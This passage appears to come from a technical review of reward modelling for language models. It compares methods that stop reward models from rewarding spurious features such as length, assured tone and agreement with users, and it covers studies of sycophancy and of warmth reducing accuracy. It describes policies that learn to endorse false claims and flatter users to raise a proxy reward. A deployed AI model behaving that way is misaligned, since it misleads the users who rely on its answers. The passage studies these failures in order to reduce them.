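length → completeness → higher true reward

length → padding → lower true reward

Intervening on length measures only the sum of these effects. If an extra paragraph adds 0.5 through completeness and subtracts 0.3 through padding, the measured effect is +0.2, which does not show that a better paragraph was possible. To separate the effects, the developer needs labels closer to the true outcome, such as separate marks for completeness and padding. Lamparth and colleagues note that separating effects this finely requires interventions, trustworthy labels of the true reward, or relationships that hold across different datasets.

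For agreement with the user, the graph is

agreement → true reward ← whether the user is right

Agreement raises the true reward when the user is right and lowers it when the user is wrong, which the arrows alone don't show. An average over all prompts hides this difference, as it did for endorsements of users' business plans. To separate the two effects, the developer needs prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong, each labelled accordingly.

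### When users are right four times out of five

Suppose users are right in 80% of prompts. Agreeing is worth +1 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong, and disagreeing is worth 0. Agreement is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6 on average. If the reward can depend only on whether the answer agrees, +0.6 is the correct reward for agreement, but training on it makes the policy endorse more false claims.

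The table shows how training with β = 1 changes a reference policy that agrees with the user half the time, whether or not the user is right.

| Reward used in training | Agreement with true claims | Agreement with false claims | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| +0.6 for any agreement | 65% | 65% | 0.39 |
| −0.6 for any agreement | 35% | 35% | 0.21 |
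| +1 for agreement, −2 more if the claim is false | 73% | 27% | 0.53 |

Rewarding all agreement improves the average answer but also makes the policy more sycophantic. With β = 0.2, the average true reward reaches 0.57, but the policy endorses 95% of false claims. A developer who tracked only the average would see steady progress. Penalising all agreement reduces the endorsement of false claims but makes the average answer worse than before training.

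Only the combined feature, agreement with a false claim, separates the two effects. A separate term for whether the claim is false would have no effect, because it would add the same constant to every answer to the prompt. The scratching robot's reward model also needed an input that combined several conditions.

The combined feature can be no more accurate than the developer's method of identifying false claims. If 20 of every 100 claims are false, a fact-checker that is right 75% of the time, for true and false claims alike, will flag 15 of the false claims but also 20 of the 80 true ones. Most of the flagged claims are therefore true, so agreeing with them is still better than disagreeing. With these numbers, penalising agreement with flagged claims is justified only if the checker is right more than 80% of the time, making it more reliable than the users, who are right 80% of the time.

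Current chatbots show a similar trade-off when developers try to suppress agreement in general. In *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in long conversations, an instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic. It also made seven of them fail significantly more often to give users validation they deserved, and about half of the new failures were severe. The study changed the instructions rather than the reward, but a blunt penalty on agreement could easily have the same effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update rationally.

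### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

It is less clear which graph describes warmth. A kind reply is often better for a worried user. But people who want to keep a relationship pleasant tend to avoid contradicting each other, so in human writing warm language often appears alongside concessions. If that shared motive fully explains the link between warmth and error, developers can separate the two in the same way that they separate an assured tone from error. But if warmth itself makes corrections less clear, some of the harm will remain.

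Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using a reward. Finally, they asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

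The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the largest rise was 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check that warmth was responsible:

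- On tests of general knowledge and mathematics the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points.
- Three of the models, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, did about as well as the originals or better. Their error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points.
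- Asking models to be warm in their standing instructions, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

The cold-style control is the strongest evidence, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude only that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default".

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that the training data mostly caused the declines. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies. These models got worse about as much as models trained on warm rewrites. On a test of common misconceptions, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points with either the original replies or the warm rewrites.

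The two results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues trained models of about 8 billion parameters on roughly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning on data unlike the test questions. That would explain part of the decline in accuracy in the smaller warm models, but not the difference between warm and cold training in the larger models.

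Shi and colleagues also found some evidence against uniform warmth. They trained the same small models on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks, with replies that were either warm throughout or suited to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might be wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table gives the results on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Higher scores mean the model was more honest.

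| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and a suitable tone did better in each. But the test has only 125 items, and its scores can change greatly for other reasons. For example, Qwen3-8B's score doubled after training on the ordinary conversations. The firm replies may also have taught the models to disagree, which changes content as well as tone.

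A suitable tone did not give the models the full benefit of both, since uniform warmth produced the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Shi and colleagues also trained one model by reinforcement learning on a reward for empathy, with extra terms for length and quality. It became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the situation of a developer with a mixed reward, though it was a single run on one small model.

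Safety research offers better evidence that warmth can be separated from giving way. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so the training data contained examples of warmth without giving way. Compared with ordinary warmth training, this made four small models less likely to comply with harmful requests while keeping them warm. All four still lost a little accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

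The results suggest that warmth and error go together by default, but that developers can at least partly separate them. How much warm training harms a model also depends on what is measured. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine after uniformly warm training on the examples closer to the test tasks, but its honesty score nearly halved. To test the link directly, a developer could write warm and cold versions of replies that correct false claims and of replies that endorse them. Training on the warm corrections and the cold ones separately would then show how much warmth itself reduces accuracy.

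### Choosing a remedy

To decide which remedy to try, the developer can create pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, have experts score them, and compare the scores for each kind of prompt. If the feature doesn't change the experts' scores on any kind of prompt, it is probably spurious. If it raises scores on some kinds of prompt and lowers them on others, this suggests a combined feature, such as agreement with a false claim. If the experts see both gains and losses in the same answer, the feature needs to be split. The table also covers rewards for an outcome and cases where no reliable labels exist.

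| Kind of mixture | Example | Remedies worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| The feature goes along with quality but does not affect it | Assured tone | Train the reward model to ignore the feature; add comparisons in which the feature and quality come apart |
| The feature has good and bad effects in the same answer | Length | Score the effects separately and reward only the good ones; avoid removing the whole feature |
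| The feature helps in some contexts and harms in others | Agreement with the user | Penalise the feature only in the harmful context, if a check can identify that context reliably enough |
| Good and bad methods reach the same rewarded outcome | Persuasion; a proof marked only on its final answer | Inspect the method as well as the outcome, or reward a different outcome |
| Nobody can label the harm, or all the judges share the bias | Flattery that every judge likes | Look for delayed outcomes or outside verdicts; until then, optimise weakly or leave the signal out |

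## Training a reward model to ignore features that do not cause quality

Good answers often have an assured tone, but the tone doesn't make them better. A developer would like the reward model to give an answer the same score when only its tone changes. Wang and colleagues call this property *counterfactual invariance* in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Developers can't train for it directly on an ordinary preference dataset, because each answer appears in only one version. Researchers have tried several indirect methods, which differ mainly in how much the developer has to know beforehand.

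### When the developer can name the feature

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, deals with length. Its reward model has two outputs, or heads, on one shared network: r_Q scores quality and r_L scores length. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that ODIN separates the quality score from length and encourages the length score to correlate with it. In outline, training minimises

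−log σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L) + λ · (|corr(r_Q, ℓ)| − corr(r_L, ℓ)),

where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, ℓ is length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two heads. The correlations encourage r_L to absorb whatever length can explain about people's choices. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

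A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. If long answers scored either very high or very low and short ones always landed in the middle, the correlation could be zero although the scores plainly depended on length. Wang and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. They sort the answers into bins by the named feature and minimise

−E[log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

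where y⁺ and y⁻ are again the preferred and rejected answers, P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) searches a flexible class of functions for the one whose average differs most between two distributions, then squares that difference. It is zero when the distributions match. The penalty works for any feature that the developer can label, but finer bins make it more expensive. To reduce discrimination, Wang and colleagues grouped demographic terms into 60 bins, which makes 1,770 pairs.

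Wang and colleagues describe matching the distributions as a necessary but not sufficient condition for invariance, so a reward model can meet it and still use the feature. When the feature and quality are correlated, the condition is not even necessary. In their sycophancy dataset, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually opens the preferred answer. A perfect reward that gave every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would average 0.8 among answers with the phrase and 0.2 among the rest. The penalty would push the reward model away from this perfect reward, even though that reward ignores the phrase. An assured tone raises the same problem because it shares a cause with correct content.

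Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty separately to the preferred and rejected answers. The perfect reward then incurs no penalty, since it scores all preferred answers alike whether or not they contain the phrase. On the sycophancy data, this version cut the policy's use of the phrase from 93% of test prompts to 20%, while the single penalty cut it only to 63%.

The separate penalties did not always outperform the single penalty. In another experiment, every training review that mentioned a particular concept, such as food, was positive, so a reward model could learn to treat the concept as a sign of approval. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalties removed almost all of this bias and raised the policy's accuracy from 59–79% to at least 97%. On film reviews, they also reduced the bias, but accuracy fell from 70–78% to 55–69%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The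 single penalty raised accuracy on film reviews to 85–90% but left more than half of the bias. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for this trade-off to future work. A developer who has identified the right feature therefore still has to check what else the penalty removed.

### When length is partly useful

Training a reward model to ignore a feature is most likely to remove something useful when the feature is partly informative. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its completeness and its padding, which vary independently and by the same amount. The true reward adds 1 per unit of completeness and subtracts 0.5 per unit of padding. The judges like both, so the proxy also adds 1 per unit of completeness but adds 0.5 per unit of padding.

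Among linear rewards that are uncorrelated with length, the closest to this proxy adds 0.25 for completeness and subtracts 0.25 for padding. In this example, every such reward has to penalise padding exactly as much as it rewards completeness, whatever their real effects are. The formula for Gaussian features gives these results:

| Reward used in training | Change in completeness | Change in padding | Change in true reward |
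|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, β = 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Proxy with length removed, β = 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.38 |
| Proxy with length removed, β = 0.32 | +0.79 | −0.79 | +1.19 |

At the same β, removing length halves the improvement, because most of the reward for completeness disappears along with the reward for padding. But the remaining reward is better aligned with the true reward. Lowering β to 0.32 lets the policy move as far from the reference as it did under the original proxy, and the gain is then close to the 1.25 that training on the true reward would give. If removing length gives disappointing results, a weaker KL penalty is therefore worth trying before abandoning the method.

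This works only because the reward model in the example can distinguish completeness from padding. If it could detect only length, removing length would leave no reward. Real reward models probably fall somewhere in between, and the separate marks for completeness and padding discussed earlier would show where each one falls.

Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on length, using a Llama-3 8B model. At similar lengths, the resulting policies generally beat the starting model more often than did policies trained on an ordinary reward with a fixed length penalty. The reward models also ranked shorter answers higher as λ increased. Either removing an unwarranted preference for length or penalising useful detail would have this effect.

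### When somebody can alter the examples

Instead of penalising a feature, the developer can add comparisons in which it no longer predicts the winner. RRM, short for robust reward model, does this without anyone writing new text. Suppose people preferred an answer in bold type about descaling a kettle to a plain answer. Liu and colleagues would expand this example as follows:

1. Draw two other examples at random, say one about pruning roses and one about train tickets. Each comes with a preferred and a rejected answer.
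2. Under the kettle prompt, pair a kettle answer with a borrowed one and label the kettle answer the winner. The plain kettle answer wins even against an answer about roses that is full of bold type.
3. Under the same prompt, pair two borrowed answers with each other. Neither addresses the question, so label them a tie.

The six answers make 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, eight compare a kettle answer with a borrowed one, and six are ties. In this larger dataset, bold type no longer predicts the winner well. The ties also directly penalise a reward model for favouring bold type. If it gave two points for bold type, it would predict that a bold answer had an 88% chance of beating a plain one in a tied pair, where the label is 50%.

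Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 33.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% for the one trained with RRM. This win rate uses a regression to adjust a judge's preferences for differences in length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

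RRM can only remove features that an answer keeps when it is paired with a different prompt, which Liu and colleagues call *context-free artifacts*. The words "Yes, you are right" are such a feature, but whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. An answer that endorses a false claim about vaccines no longer does so when paired with an unrelated question, so the new pairs provide no evidence about false agreement. A reward model could also learn not to reward bold type in irrelevant answers but still reward it in relevant ones.

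CROME, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also rewrites the answers. The developer does not have to list the spurious features, because a language model lists the features that do matter. For a question about rewiring a lamp, the procedure might run like this:

1. The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the attributes of a good answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
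2. It rewrites an answer so that one attribute gets worse and the rest change as little as possible. Here it leaves out the instruction to unplug the lamp. The original is labelled the winner. For a weak answer, the model improves an attribute instead, and the rewrite wins.
3. Both versions go under an unrelated question, such as one about the capital of Peru, and count as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training uses only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

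The rewrite in step 2 is both shorter and less safe, so this pair alone could teach the reward model to prefer long answers. Step 3 shows the model the same difference in length in a case where the extra length adds no value. In principle, this works better than a length penalty when a feature is partly informative, because the model still rewards the useful step.

The loss for the winning and losing pairs is again Bradley–Terry. Each tie adds

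−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built on Gemma-2-9B and trained to compare two answers directly. "Hard chat" consists of conversations where the better answer is hard to identify.

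| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

CROME's advantage over RRM was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, at 83.2% against 82.0% overall. On reWordBench, which alters the test items without changing their meaning, the Gemma version of CROME did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But it was still quite sensitive to these alterations, with accuracy about 20% lower than on the original items, compared with a drop of about 22% for RRM.

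CROME's advantage held up under stronger selection. Srivastava and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of N answers, then had GPT-4 compare the chosen answers. With N = 4, CROME's choices won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's choices and lost 14%. With N = 32, they won 45% and lost 22%, so the ratio stayed at about two to one. Choosing the best of 32 answers is still much weaker optimisation than a long run of reinforcement learning.

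CROME's main weakness is that it depends on how the language model judges quality. If that model treats an agreeable tone as part of a good answer, the rewrites will teach the reward model to value it. A very strong language model does not seem to be essential, though. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the examples, CROME scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary reward model. The supporting theory also assumes that the features that matter do not cause the spurious ones, which is false for length because completeness makes answers longer.

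### When nobody has named the feature

CausalRM tries to find the irrelevant features by itself. In an ordinary reward model, the network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split h into two shorter lists. The 128 numbers in z_c should hold what matters for quality, and the 512 in z_n should hold everything else. The reward head, which computes the score, sees only z_c. The whole model apart from the adversary trains to minimise

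L_pref + λ₁ · KL_c + λ₂ · L_rec + λ₃ · KL_n − λ₄ · L_adv.

- L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss on scores computed from z_c.
- KL_c limits how much information z_c can carry, so that it keeps mainly what helps to predict people's choices.
- L_rec is the squared error when another small network rebuilds h from z_c and z_n together. It prevents the model from simply discarding information and gives z_n something to hold.
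- KL_n keeps z_n from growing without limit.
- L_adv is the loss of an *adversary*, a small network that tries to predict people's choices from z_n. The adversary trains to lower this loss, and the rest of the model trains to raise it.

A *gradient reversal layer* between z_n and the adversary allows the opposing updates in a single pass. It leaves z_n unchanged on the way to the adversary but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so an update that would have made z_n more informative about people's choices makes it less informative.

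It is not obvious why this should remove a spurious feature from the reward, because the adversary acts on z_n, which the reward head never uses. If people in the data tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the adversary removes information about length from z_n. Reconstruction still requires that information, and z_c is the only other place to encode it. KL_c counteracts this by limiting the information in z_c, but it does not distinguish spurious predictors from genuine ones. Yang and colleagues prove that z_c recovers the right factors if, among other conditions, its distribution stays the same across environments in which the spurious features vary, but no term in the loss enforces this condition.

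CausalRM nevertheless performed well in tests. Yang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model and two alternatives: GoalRM, which learns to represent the goal of a response by contrasting preferred responses with rejected ones, and InfoRM, which limits the information in a single, unsplit list. They then used each reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In each cell below, the first figure is for test data like the training data and the second is for other datasets.

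| Reward model | Its accuracy in mathematics | Its accuracy in dialogue | Policy's accuracy in mathematics after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% / 83.0% | 70.6% / 59.7% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% / 82.2% | 71.1% / 60.7% | 72.5% / 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% / 82.5% | 70.8% / 59.8% | 48.0% / 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 72.3% / 62.3% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 66.9% and 80.0%, so CausalRM helped a good deal, although GoalRM came within two points of it. Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. InfoRM's accuracy was less than two points below the ordinary reward model's, but the policy trained with it scored 20 to 33 points lower, largely because that policy stopped giving final answers in the required format.

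The language model Qwen3-Max compared the policies on dialogue data similar to the training data. The CausalRM policy won 55% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 12%. Against the GoalRM policy, it won 42% and lost 16%. Two other judging models also favoured CausalRM.

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematical answers by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. The ordinary reward model also varied more than CausalRM, and like the MMD penalty and ODIN, it tended to give shorter answers higher scores on this task. A developer who assumed the usual bias towards longer answers and added a fixed length penalty would have increased the bias towards shorter ones.

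CausalRM's sycophancy test added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both kinds in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM also reached 70.6% accuracy, against 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 66.7% for ODIN, although both of those methods were given information about the phrase. An answer can open with this phrase and still correct the user, so the experiment measures resistance to a stock phrase, which is a much easier problem than the endorsement of false beliefs.

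More convincing evidence comes from a test that changed quality directly. Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer of correct mathematical solutions with a wrong one. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. CausalRM's score is more sensitive to the final answer, although it did not fall for about one altered solution in seven.

In mathematics, removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while removing the two KL terms lowered it by 10 to 11 points. The limits on information may therefore matter more than the adversary. These results do not show whether z_c holds the causes of quality or just a compact set of good predictors. The method increased the training time of the mathematics reward model only slightly, from 6.2 to 6.5 hours.

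In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good answer should reveal the question. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from a sparse representation of the answer. Each of their 20,000 prompts had four answers from different sources, so the decoder had to rely on what the four had in common, mostly the prompt's subject and purpose. Differences in style tended to cancel out.

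The squared error of the reconstruction, s, is low when an answer fits its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) + k · (s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))).

This loss fits the sum r + k · s to people's choices. The trained r is therefore the ordinary reward minus k · s, which lowers the score of answers that fit their prompts poorly.

In 87.7% of pairs, the decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. The figure was 83.3% when Lu and colleagues used 80,000 prompts with one answer each, so several answers per prompt helped more than additional prompts. The decoder did no better than chance, at 48.7%, at distinguishing answers people had preferred from those they had rejected. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the signal adds information that the preference labels lack. It also means that the signal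 cannot replace those labels when an answer is relevant but false.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Under best-of-8, the length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%. The test for length bias used RATE's method of rewriting twice to produce a long and a short version of each answer. The ordinary reward model gave the same one of the two lengths a higher score in about three-quarters of pairs, while the new model's split was close to even. The new model also scored a long answer that stayed on the subject above one that drifted in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

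Safety is the exception. A refusal contains little information about how to do what the user asked, so it can look irrelevant. Lu and colleagues switched the extra term off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% with a smaller model. With RRM, which also favours relevant answers, accuracy fell further in their tests, to 81.0% with the larger model. RRM's labelling rule may be partly responsible, since it still labels a rejected answer that complies with a harmful request as better than a harmless answer to another question. However, RRM improved safety in four of the six set-ups that Srivastava and colleagues tried.

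### Choosing between the methods

The results in the table come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The figures for ODIN come from a comparison by Yang and colleagues, and the others come from each method's own developers.

| Method | What the developer must know | Extra cost | Main evidence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | That length is the problem | A second head | Accuracy in mathematics rose from 67.9% to 68.8% | Removes useful length along with padding |
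| MMD penalty | The feature, with a label for every answer | Comparing every pair of bins | Use of a sycophantic phrase fell from 93% to 20% of prompts | Removes useful signal, as on film reviews |
| RRM | That the feature does not depend on the prompt | Up to 14 new pairs per example | Length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% | Misses agreement and other features that depend on the prompt |
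| CROME | Which attributes make an answer good | Rewriting and filtering by language models | Two wins for every loss under best-of-32 | Copies the rewriting model's mistakes about quality |
| CausalRM | Nothing about the feature, but relevant and irrelevant features must be separable | About 5% more training time | Policy's accuracy in mathematics was 74.0% instead of 67.8% | Keeps a spurious feature that predicts choices well |
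| Intent reconstruction | Nothing about the feature, but good answers must reveal their prompts | Extra answers and a small decoder | Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% | Marks down refusals and misses relevant falsehoods |

For a feature that is spurious and easy to label, such as a stock phrase, the separate MMD penalties are a reasonable first choice. CROME is a better fit for length because it can keep the reward for a useful step. When the developer does not know what is wrong, CausalRM takes little effort to try. The CausalRM paper reports tests after reinforcement learning as well as on fixed answers. Both are needed because a reward model can pass every test on fixed answers and still fail once a policy has optimised against it.

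Agreement with the user needs a different approach, because its value depends on whether the user is right. CROME could help if the rewriting model could identify the user's false claims and produce pairs of answers that differed only in whether they corrected those claims. The result would then be only as reliable as that model's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

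## Splitting the reward into separately scored parts

A developer can score several qualities separately and decide how much each counts, instead of training one score to ignore a feature. For example, an assistant's answers might get one score for substance and another for honesty. The developer can then see when an answer has a high total only because of its substance. Whether this keeps the policy from learning dishonesty depends on how the developer combines the scores and whether they measure different things.

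### One model with nineteen scores

An early example is ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on an existing one in four steps:

1. They gathered eight datasets in which people or language models had rated answers on named qualities, 19 in all, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1.
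2. They removed the existing model's output layer and fitted a new one that predicts all 19 ratings.
3. They added a small network, the *gate*, that reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, which sum to 1.
4. They trained the gate on people's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the rest of the model fixed.

The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so a policy cannot shift them by changing its answer. Safety can get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and almost none when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

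Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, and with no negative weights any combination of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each rating r_i with

r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity,

choosing λ_i so that the result had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Like the other methods that remove length, this can take away credit for thoroughness along with credit for padding.

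ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on and 89.3 for a model about forty times its size. Its largest gain over the ordinary model was on hard conversations, from 65.1 to 76.8.

The weights are harder to interpret than the names of the ratings suggest. In an example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues' documentation for the model, the request is for synonyms of "beautiful", yet the largest weight, 0.20, goes to the complexity of computer code. The gate was trained only to predict people's choices, and the weights it learned do that without making much sense to a reader.

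A more serious drawback of setting the weights this way is that if the judges tend to choose flattering answers over honest ones, the gate can fit their choices by giving honesty little weight. Even an accurate honesty score may then have no effect. To correct a preference the judges share, the developer has to set the honesty weight another way.

### Sums, products and required criteria

Suppose reply A scores 0.9 on substance and 0.1 on honesty, while reply B scores 0.6 on both.

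| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| Sum with substance counted twice | 1.9 | 1.8 | A |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.36 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Substance score, or 0 if honesty is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | B |

Under a sum, enough substance can pay for any amount of dishonesty. Reply A wins as soon as substance weighs more than 1.67 times as much as honesty, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the policy learns. (How to set the weight on a harmful part, or turn it into a constraint, belongs with penalties.)

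When two scores are multiplied, raising one adds more to the product if the other is high. Raising A's substance by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its product, while raising its honesty by 0.1 adds 0.09, so training pushes hardest on the lowest score. But ranking replies by product depends on where the scale starts, while ranking them by sum does not. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reply that scores 0.5 on both parts has a higher product than one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 (0.25 against 0.18). If the same marks run from 1 to 2, the uneven reply has the higher product (2.28 against 2.25). Raw reward-model scores can also be negative, and two bad scores of −2 and −3 multiply to +6. Scores should therefore be put on a scale with a meaningful zero before they are multiplied.

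The minimum goes further and gives no credit for improving the better score. With many scores, it also tends to select the one with the largest downward error, so one erratic judge can steer training.

A required criterion gives the strongest protection if its score is reliable, but it has two drawbacks. An honesty mark of 0.5 gets the same reward as a mark of 1, so the reward doesn't encourage further improvement once the policy passes. And if every answer to a prompt fails, all of them get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues with two formatting constraints, the half-points amounted to a sum and the all-or-nothing reward to a product. Each sometimes succeeded where the other failed.

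### How a second bad measure can correct the first

Economists have studied the same problem in pay design. Feltham and Xie (1994) and Baker (2002) analysed an employer who cannot measure an employee's contribution and has to base pay on a related measure.

Let an employee put effort a₁ into informing customers and a₂ into sounding sure of things that the evidence does not support. A negative a₂ is work spent on removing that false certainty. The effort costs the employee ½(a₁² + a₂²). With the weights from the earlier example of informativeness and confidence, the true value of the work is V = a₁ − a₂, but the employer can only measure P = a₁ + 0.5a₂ and pays b for each unit of it. The employee maximises pay minus the cost of effort, which gives

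a₁ = b and a₂ = 0.5b.

A higher b increases effort but doesn't change how it is divided. The value of the work minus its cost is 0.5b − 0.625b², which reaches a maximum of 0.1 at b = 0.4. If the employer could pay for V itself, the maximum would be 1. At b = 1 the net value is −0.125, so an incentive that strong is worse than none. In general, the share of the possible gain that a single measure can achieve is the squared cosine of the angle between the measure's weights and the true ones, which is 0.1 here.

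Now suppose the employer finds another measure, Q = a₁ + 2a₂. Taken alone, Q is worse than P, because it pays twice as much for false certainty as for information. But

2P − Q = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₁ − 2a₂ = a₁ − a₂ = V.

Rewarding P and penalising Q reproduces the true value exactly. This only requires Q to be distorted in different proportions from P, so Q can be a poor measure on its own. ArmoRM uses the same idea to correct for verbosity, taking a score that nobody wants to maximise and subtracting it from the others. The algebra also holds for training with a KL penalty if the features are Gaussian and uncorrelated, where the penalty replaces the cost of effort.

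This works poorly when the two measures are nearly alike. If the second one is a₁ + 0.6a₂, the employer can still recover V, but only by taking 16 times the first measure minus 15 times the second. Suppose each measure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The combination 2P − Q then has an error of about 2.2, while the combination of the two similar measures has an error of about 22, which would hide any difference between employees. The employer also has to know the weights in P and Q to choose the right combination. And two measures can correct for only two activities. If the employee discovers a third that raises P and does nothing for customers, the correction no longer holds, and a policy under strong optimisation is good at finding such activities.

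### When the scores overlap

So it matters whether a reward model's separate scores measure different things. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM's internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. ArmoRM's cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, and no pair counted as unrelated. In a Skywork reward model with a single output, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. Having separate outputs may have made some of the directions less similar, but at least two were still almost the same.

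Nadaf also listed the ten internal components that contributed most to each quality. The lists overlapped by 43–67% in ArmoRM and 82–100% in the Skywork model, and the lower overlap in ArmoRM again suggests some separation. This is weak evidence, because when Nadaf swapped components between good and bad answers, the effect on the score barely correlated with the components' measured contributions. That check used one pair of answers per quality.

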